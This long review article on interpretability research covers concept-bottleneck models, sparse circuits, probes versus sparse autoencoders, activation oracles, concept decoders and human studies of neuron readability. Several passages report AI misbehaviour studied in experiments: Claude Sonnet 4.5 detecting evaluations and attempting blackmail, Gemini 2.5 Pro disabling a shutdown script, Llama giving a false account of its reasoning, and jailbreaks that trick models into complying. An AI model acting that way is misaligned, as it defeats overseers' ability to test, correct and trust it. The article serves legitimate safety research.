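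A network can meet the training losses for a readable layer and still carry much of its information outside the readable part. Steerling makes this easy because its residual is defined as whatever the other two parts of the state leave out. The three parts therefore always add up to exactly what the transformer produced, and would do so even if the named concepts were useless.

Guide Labs tested a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Concept contribution necessarily rose to 100%, but accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell from about 36% to 31%, and the loss was clearly worse throughout training. The residual had evidently contributed something important, and the team decided to keep it.

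The unknown concepts are a larger gap, because concept contribution counts them together with the known ones. In the invented "labrador" example, the contribution would be 90% even though named concepts supply only 4 of the 10 points. Steerling-8B's 88% therefore doesn't measure how much its predictions depend on concepts named in advance. Someone still has to interpret the unknown concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

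Building the concepts into the model did not guarantee control over it. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to its activations. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the steering. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes. On scales from 0 to 2, the final base model scored 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for text quality. Describing the concept in the prompt, which was tested on the earlier version, scored lower for expressing the concept (0.91) but higher for text quality (1.59).

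The evidence on this point is stronger for the weight-sparse circuits, because the researchers froze everything outside them and the model could still do the task. Steerling's module explains only the last step, and its 32 transformer layers are as hard to read as those of other models. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Whose understanding do the metrics measure?

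None of Steerling's four metrics involves a person. For known concept alignment, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept promotes fit the concept's name. The same model wrote the names, so any mistakes it made in writing them may also affect its judgments.

Guide Labs tested its concept names in a study with people. Nine participants saw words typical of passages with a given concept. In 55% of their responses, they thought the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the text, but the study didn't test whether they also suit what Steerling-8B computes.

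The concept loss is hard to interpret for a different reason. Nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. In one of Guide Labs' evaluations, passages had about eight predicted concepts each. If that is typical, a model that gave all 33,732 labels the same probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Steerling-8B's loss, rounded to 0.002, may not be much lower.

Sparse CLIP's main interpretability score is also automatic, using OpenAI's original CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The sparser of the two models that Qin and colleagues trained scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. But a feature that responded to two similar dog breeds would score well even if nobody could say why it responded to those two, while a detector of V shapes could score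 badly because it responded to images as different as cats and cars.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by counting a circuit's connections, and acknowledge that this doesn't fully capture what people mean by the term. They also spent a day working on each circuit, which comes closer to testing human understanding, though the people who did this had also designed the models.

### How far these models are from the largest ones

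Kimi K3 has about 350 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B, and the weight-sparse models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. The memory of the team's processors limited Sparse CLIP to a list 72 times the usual length.

Steerling's method looks the easiest to scale. With the same list of concepts, the module would make up less than 1% of a leading model's parameters. But a larger model would presumably learn more concepts, and anything missing from the list would end up in the unknown part or the residual. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 1,000 times the number of concepts Guide Labs has named.

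Weight-sparse models may be more useful for studying ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the model write a colon, had a weaker effect.

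Using this method to explain everything a leading model does would take far too much compute, so the researchers suggest training a sparse partner only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

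## The view that explanations should be judged by use, whatever their unit

Explaining only narrow behaviours, such as deception, already means giving up on explaining a whole leading model. Some researchers go further and doubt that the field needs to agree on a unit of explanation at all. They start from a question, such as whether a model behaves well only because it detects that someone is testing it, and answer it with the simplest tool that works, which might be a feature, a circuit or a conversation with the model.

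Their favourite example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests, and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked no better than the direction from the single pair of prompts.

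But the 8% depends on which direction they chose. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Someone still has to judge which result is closer to how the model would behave in real use.

### Linear probes against sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team came to this view partly through disappointment with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error, then realised that nobody could say how useful a lower error was. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, which they could describe without mentioning interpretability.

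The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a layer's activations by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w · x + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b, and a score above zero means "harmful". Suppose a layer has three neurons, w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −3. A prompt with activations (3, 1, 2) scores 6 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 4, so the probe flags it. A prompt with activations (1, 2, 1) scores −2, so the probe does not flag it.

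An SAE probe uses feature strengths, usually only a few, instead of activations. Smith and colleagues thought this might help with unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training examples, whereas a few clean features should capture only the differences that matter.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into complying) to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data.

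The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had hoped for an advantage. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

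Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE had evidently discarded relevant information. But the result doesn't show that features are the wrong units for describing the layer. The model may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be combining many weaker signals. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find accidental formatting differences between the collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and had removed those differences before training the linear probes.

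Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs on difficult detection tasks, where they seemed most likely to help. They performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The same researchers suggest in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared eight detection methods on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. SAE features did worse than linear probes on every model, and wider SAEs didn't close the gap.

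Nanda concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. This fits the discovery of the internal-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned these lessons into a general way of working. Researchers start from a goal they can't yet measure, such as making future models behave the same whether or not someone is testing them. They then choose a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

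DeepMind's team aims to follow its curiosity for about two weeks before looking for a measurable prediction that would confirm what it has found. The prediction should concern the model's behaviour, because a behavioural change, such as more frequent blackmail after an intervention, is stronger evidence than a plausible label on an SAE feature.

Sometimes the method that takes the least effort doesn't involve the middle layers. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even after it was asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let the shutdown happen. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

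Nanda and his co-authors don't want everyone to abandon complete reverse engineering, but they call it one bet among several and would judge it by the same practical tasks. They see no sign that SAEs' reconstruction error will disappear, or that readable networks will become efficient enough to replace leading models. A few months earlier, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

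They also acknowledge that researchers can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the goal. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do well on a benchmark containing them but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into readable components and explaining how they interact, as in its work on sparse features and attribution graphs. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, and that it now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks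 by AI systems on real computers.

One of Lindsey's reasons also implies that the simplest tools have limits. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it disabled the script, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will need to study activations to answer questions they can now answer from text.

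The team also wants to describe models' thinking at several levels of abstraction. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a middle layer without first splitting the layer into features. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a collection of text to get one fixed conversion from the layer's activations to words. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a table to each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In early tests, this version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

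DeepMind and Anthropic still differ on method. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for example, began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model to think it was in real use.

### Activation oracles

Researchers can train a second language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, instead of choosing a unit and labelling it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) did this for four models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

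An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each placeholder receives one list of activations, v, from the model under study. The oracle adds it to its own activations at that position, h, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

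If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Scaling v = (0, 20) to that length gives (0, 5), so the oracle continues with h + (0, 5) = (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two sets of activations, without separate adjustments.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the instructions a model had received, such as whether it was supposed to talk like a pirate.
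- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true.
- Predictions of the tokens just before or after a stretch of text, given only the activations for that stretch. These need no labels, so any collection of text can provide them.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, training took only 90 hours of processor time.

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some helped a user guess a word without saying it. The oracle received activations from halfway through the network and a direct question about the secret. It named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used the model's internals managed 4%. Other models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and on these the oracle scored 59% against 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's text did better than the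 oracle.

An oracle could answer correctly without interpreting the activations, by reconstructing the original text from them (text inversion) and answering from that text. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. Some of the information must have come from what the model had learned. But the open models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions, so the oracles failed to recover most of what the models had learned.

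A later paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), proposes improving the oracles with better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger signal at the placeholders, but it still cites text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The oracles also guess often, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training can also make an oracle miss particular concepts. An oracle's report of no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

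### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make a trained reader easier to check by splitting it into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, for each token, keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, much as a TopK SAE does. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, and receives only these concepts and a question. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Anyone who doubts an answer can look up the concepts it was based on.

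The team first trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of ordinary web text. Llama processed the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. After 72 million tokens, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about how Llama represents its user, for example as married or unmarried.

In one test, the researchers disguised harmful requests as part of a dream, which tricked Llama into answering them. The decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%. In another test, they asked Llama for a very large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever trick, while the decoder was much more likely to mention the shortcut.

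The limit of 16 concepts makes the answers easier to check, but it can remove information a user needs. The decoder did best on the secret shortcuts when the team bypassed the encoder and gave it the full activations. On one type of jailbreak, bypassing the encoder more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The concepts were also less useful for discovery than SAE features. When the researchers added a concept to Llama's activations, an SAE's list contained more directly relevant features.

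Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check surprising answers. Llama usually says that it refuses harmful requests to protect the user, but about half the time the decoder said that Llama was worried about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This only weakly supports the decoder's answer, because the same description also covered full stops and references to future events. The researchers had also asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, which may have prompted such an answer.

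The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9, which would make sense if these were dates. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in more than 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, so an intervention also supports the explanation.

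### What "scalable end-to-end" means

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the decoders, calls this approach *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* in a 2025 essay. "End-to-end" means that researchers train the whole reader on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations, instead of designing each step by hand. It doesn't mean that the explanation covers every step from the model's input to its output. "Scalable" means that more data and computing power should improve the reader.

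Steinhardt thinks sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. A trained reader could just as well express its information as logical formulas, which might better show how ideas combine. The units of an explanation would then depend on what people can use, while the reader would have to handle whatever units the network has.

The evidence that such readers improve with scale is still limited. The decoders did better on most tests as training increased to 72 million tokens, but the interpretability of their concepts levelled off soon afterwards. With enough data, SAEs that used 50 features at a time overtook the decoders. All of these experiments used one model with eight billion parameters.

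### The case for a complete account

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values, where each printout gives little information and may mislead. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks it would be especially useful when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is secretly scheming. He also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning on a future model.

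Success on chosen tasks also can't show what a method missed elsewhere. Researchers know the oracle's 79% failure rate at naming secret words only because someone had planted the words. In an audit of a new model, nobody would know how many secrets it held. Nanda's criticism of Cammarata in Hindustan Times relies on the same point, but Nanda sees no realistic way to get a complete picture.

A further problem is that a trained reader is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle gives answers without showing the mechanism behind them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such a reader can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that researchers who chase scores tend to neglect understanding. The concepts in Predictive Concept Decoders address part of this objection, but their descriptions may be wrong,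 and the step from concepts to answer is still opaque.

One commenter on Gao's essay argues that his goal is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Even a complete answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might change the answer. The commenter adds that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, it's unclear how that differs from the pragmatic approach.

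The two sides also measure success differently. DeepMind's team considers a method successful if it solves a proxy task better than simpler methods do, and if solving that task should make people more confident about the larger goal. The task can itself be about understanding, as when researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Steinhardt would also reward a reader for how well people perform with its help.

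Gao proposes tests of the explanation itself. In one, researchers replace a network's activations with those predicted from the written explanations and check that the network still works as well. Goodfire's attempt to repair a model using predictions from neuron descriptions was a partial version of this test. In another, they check that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by replacing every activation that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right.

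Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field has devised, so he would begin with weaker tests and smaller models. An early success would be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. He thinks building it would teach researchers a lot about how to do the same for GPT-2.

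## Does the middle become harder to read as models and datasets grow?

Starting with GPT-1 makes sense if small models are easier to understand than large ones. Researchers have tested this in image classifiers by showing people examples of what activates a unit and asking them to predict how it will respond to new photographs.

### Guessing which photograph activates a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on middle layers, using InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. One photograph came from the very top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the very bottom, which made the task as easy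 as possible. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images made by feature visualization. With ordinary photographs, they reached 92% and answered almost four seconds faster. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result (91% with photographs, 72% with synthetic images), and experts did no better than lay people. Neurons that earlier articles had picked out as especially clear weren't significantly easier than random ones.

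Two remarks in the paper look more important now than they did then. Three participants said they had relied heavily on the weakly activating images to decide, and the researchers were often surprised that people had found the right photograph at all.

### Nine models of different sizes

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave the same task to more than 1,900 people online, this time for 767 randomly chosen units from nine models. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for careless answers. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for every model. They scored no higher on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and they scored lower on the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Units were no easier to read in models with 13 times as many parameters or 400 times as many training images.

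The researchers chose the number of units so they could detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. They could have missed a smaller effect of size.

They also made the task harder for two of the models, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. Participants had to compare photographs from about the 99th percentile of a unit's activations with photographs from the opposite end, rather than the most extreme ones. The top photographs still activated the unit more than about 99% of others did, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original task weren't reliably easy in the harder one. A score of 80% therefore means that people can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but they may have little idea of how it responds to the rest.

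### An automatic version for 835 models

The nine-model experiment cost about $12,000, too much to repeat for every new model. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, they subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating examples from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones. An invented question might look like this:

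| | Similarity to strong examples | Similarity to weak examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph that activates the unit strongly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Photograph that activates it weakly | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The gap between the two differences is 0.40. A standard function, σ, turns this gap into a probability of choosing correctly:

probability = σ(scale × gap)

With a scale of 5, the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. A unit's score is the average over 20 such questions. The researchers set the scale using 5% of the units that people had already rated.

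For individual units, the automatic scores correlated at 0.80 with the human ones, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. The team also used the scores to predict which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 people would find easiest and hardest, and the results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The averages ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (the correlation was between −0.5 and −0.6). Much of the difference between models came from a minority of very unclear units. The same trade-off appeared as a single ResNet-50 trained. Its score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images and then declined as accuracy rose, perhaps because the network first learned simple detectors for colours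 and shapes, then replaced them with more complicated ones.

Within a network, wider layers scored higher. The superposition hypothesis predicts this if extra neurons reduce the need for features to share them, although width also tends to change with depth. The result suggests that how a model grows may matter more than its size.

GoogLeNet's first place deserves some caution because DreamSim measures only how alike images look. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron would probably score badly because it responds to images that look different from each other, though a person could quickly see what they have in common. If more capable models have more neurons like this one, the automatic score would underestimate how interpretable they are.

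### Choosing correctly without understanding the neuron

Participants can sometimes find the right photograph by elimination. If all the weakly activating examples show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to.

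If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants). Both results are reliably above chance, so the shortcut works, and it works better for ResNet-50.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 experiment | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
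| Improvement, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Improvement as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking. But ResNet-50 started higher, so it had only 40 points left to gain, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. If you divide each model's improvement by the points it had left to gain, the two are practically tied, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. The improvements also differ by only 3.4 points, and the uncertainty in the two baselines alone is about three points either way.

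So the control doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more readable model, though it undermines any ranking of models whose 2023 scores differ by only a few points. The finding that size brought no large gain is more secure, because baselines would have to vary a great deal between models to hide such a gain, but baselines haven't been measured for the other seven models. The automatic score may have the same weakness, because resemblance to the weakly activating examples also raises it.

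### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no second photograph to rule out. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models about the same size as ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone.

The units were features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons, and a model with confusing neurons could still have clear features. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel saw no strong benefit from sparse autoencoders on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but on a less readable layer of ResNet-50, the features raised the score from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

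To choose comparable features, Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs, one for each of 559 broad classes, and found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then did one of two things:

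- In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active.
- In the naming task, they described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

The pointing score depends on the new photograph's heat map. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one the participant clicked, and m the share with a lower value than the map's average:

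score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose m is 0.7. A click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. A random click would average 0.40 in this example, and less on a map with a larger m, so features with small hot spots are at a slight disadvantage.

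For naming, a separate CLIP model measured how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. A language model measured how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (score × 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Pointing, with a different kind of heat map | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
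| Naming: fit with the images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Naming: agreement between people | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in pointing and agreement. A feature can evidently seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask how clear a feature looks.

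Sparse autoencoder quality doesn't seem to explain the ranking. SigLIP's autoencoder had the best reconstruction, yet people's descriptions of its features fitted the images worst. Counting only features that also appeared in a second autoencoder with a different random start changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a different kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtook ViT-S. The design may also have favoured the supervised models. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the chosen features were those that mattered most for telling ImageNet's classes apart, the kind of task the supervised models were trained on. Features that mattered for another task might have given a different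 ranking.

### Capability, locality and broad categories

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects, and identifying which patches belong to the same object. They concluded that readability and capability are largely independent.

Six models are too few to support that, because a correlation across six models has to reach about 0.81 in magnitude to count as significant. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with outlining were between −0.54 and −0.77. The correlations with classification accuracy were almost the same as in the study of 835 models, where the negative relationship was clear. Both studies may have found the same moderate tendency for more accurate models to be less readable, but only the larger study had enough models to confirm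 it.

The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heat map with n cells, the researchers computed:

locality = (√n − sum/length)/(√n − 1)

Here "sum" is the total of all the values, and "length" is the square root of the total of their squares. In a map with four cells, the result is 1 if all the activity is in one cell and 0 if all four are equally active. If two cells are equally active and the other two are inactive, the result is 2 − 2/√2 ≈ 0.59.

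Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score, 0.99 with how well descriptions fitted the images, and 0.82 with agreement. This is probably because people can see where to look when a feature is active only on an animal's ear, but have to guess what the active areas have in common when they cover half the photograph.

DINOv3 fits this account. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it was much easier to read than DINOv2 while still being one of the most capable models in the group. A capable foundation model therefore need not be as hard to read as DINOv2 or SigLIP. But the two DINO models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that the local training objective made DINOv3 easier to read.

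The measure also doesn't capture how close together the active cells are, only how concentrated the activity is. Two active cells score 0.59 whether they are side by side or in opposite corners. A second measure, based on how well the heat maps compress, gives better scores to activity that is grouped together, but it was significantly related only to agreement.

Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023 by comparing units within each convolutional network. Neither the contrast within a unit's activation map nor the share of positions where the unit was inactive predicted how well people understood it. The studies used different units and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if features are easier to understand because they are local, the effect should also appear among the features of a single model. Checking for it across the several hundred or more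 features in each model would be a much stronger test than comparing six averages.

The other predictor was whether a model groups things into the same broad categories as people. For example, people judge a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. On one large collection of such judgments, a model's agreement with people correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures of readability. On a second collection, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which of two butterfly species looks more like a third, did not predict readability. Neither did whether a model relied on the same parts of an image as people.

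That makes more than 30 correlations on the same six models, so one or two could easily be significant by chance. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that locality and broad agreement may vary together, in which case six models can't show which of the two matters.

### Parameters, data, objective and architecture

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. The ones that come closest to isolating a cause are these:

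| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | width, and so the number of parameters | little difference |
| Supervised ViT-S and ViT-B | size of the model and of the autoencoder's dictionary | pointing and agreement improve, fit of descriptions doesn't change |
| ResNet-50 and its robust version | training objective | clearer synthetic images, little difference with photographs |
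| ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | architecture, at a similar size | both below GoogLeNet |
| ResNet-50 or ViT-B and its CLIP counterpart (2023) | data and objective | little difference on average |
| Supervised ViT-B and the four foundation models | data and objective | foundation models less readable |

The evidence gives no reason to expect models with more parameters to be harder to read. Of the two supervised transformers, the larger, ViT-B, was easier to point with than ViT-S, but this is only one pair, and ViT-B also had twice as many dictionary features.

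The training objective seems to affect how easily people can interpret units, at least from synthetic images. People given synthetic examples predicted unit responses significantly better for the robust ResNet-50, which was trained on deliberately misleading images, than for the ordinary version.

None of the comparisons changes only the amount of data. The scores for the 835 models could help, because they include pairs of models that both learned from class labels but trained on different amounts of data. For example, one ConvNeXt-Small trained on standard ImageNet alone, and another trained first on a much larger version of ImageNet. Comparing many such pairs would separate the effect of more data from the effect of learning from captions.

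The range of sizes is also narrow. The largest model in the 2023 experiment has 89 million parameters, and the 2026 study used models of about the same size. Some of the 835 models are larger, but people checked the automatic score only on the smaller ones. Kimi K3 is more than 30,000 times as large as the biggest model in the 2023 experiment, so applying these results to it is almost entirely extrapolation.

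### Are the middle layers the hardest?

Colin and colleagues studied only each model's last representation, so their results are not direct evidence about the middle. Other experiments compared layers but found the hard-to-read ones in different places.

In the 2023 experiment, a unit's depth didn't predict its readability in most models. In the two CLIP models, however, later layers were clearly easier to read than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear. This is the most direct evidence from human participants on how the middle changes as datasets grow, but again the training objective changed along with the data.

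The automatic scores for 835 models started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily through the middle, and dropped again in the last tenth. By this measure, the layers hardest to read come before the middle.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 non-experts both rated the middle layers of vision transformers as less interpretable than the early and late ones. They judged random neurons and sparse features from every layer without knowing which were which, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Features scored higher than neurons in every layer. The middle layers often had features for abstract properties, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. It takes considerable effort to see what these features mean.

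A rater who spends a few moments on each feature would probably mark such a feature "no", so part of the dip may reflect how quickly people judge. That would also make the dip hard to compare with the automatic scores, which depend only on whether images look alike. None of these experiments followed the middle layers of one kind of model as it grew.

### Why language models can look more readable

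Cammarata's audit found a single main job for about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, which is about 360 times as large as the largest model in the 2023 experiment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the vision results, because the two lines of research test different things.

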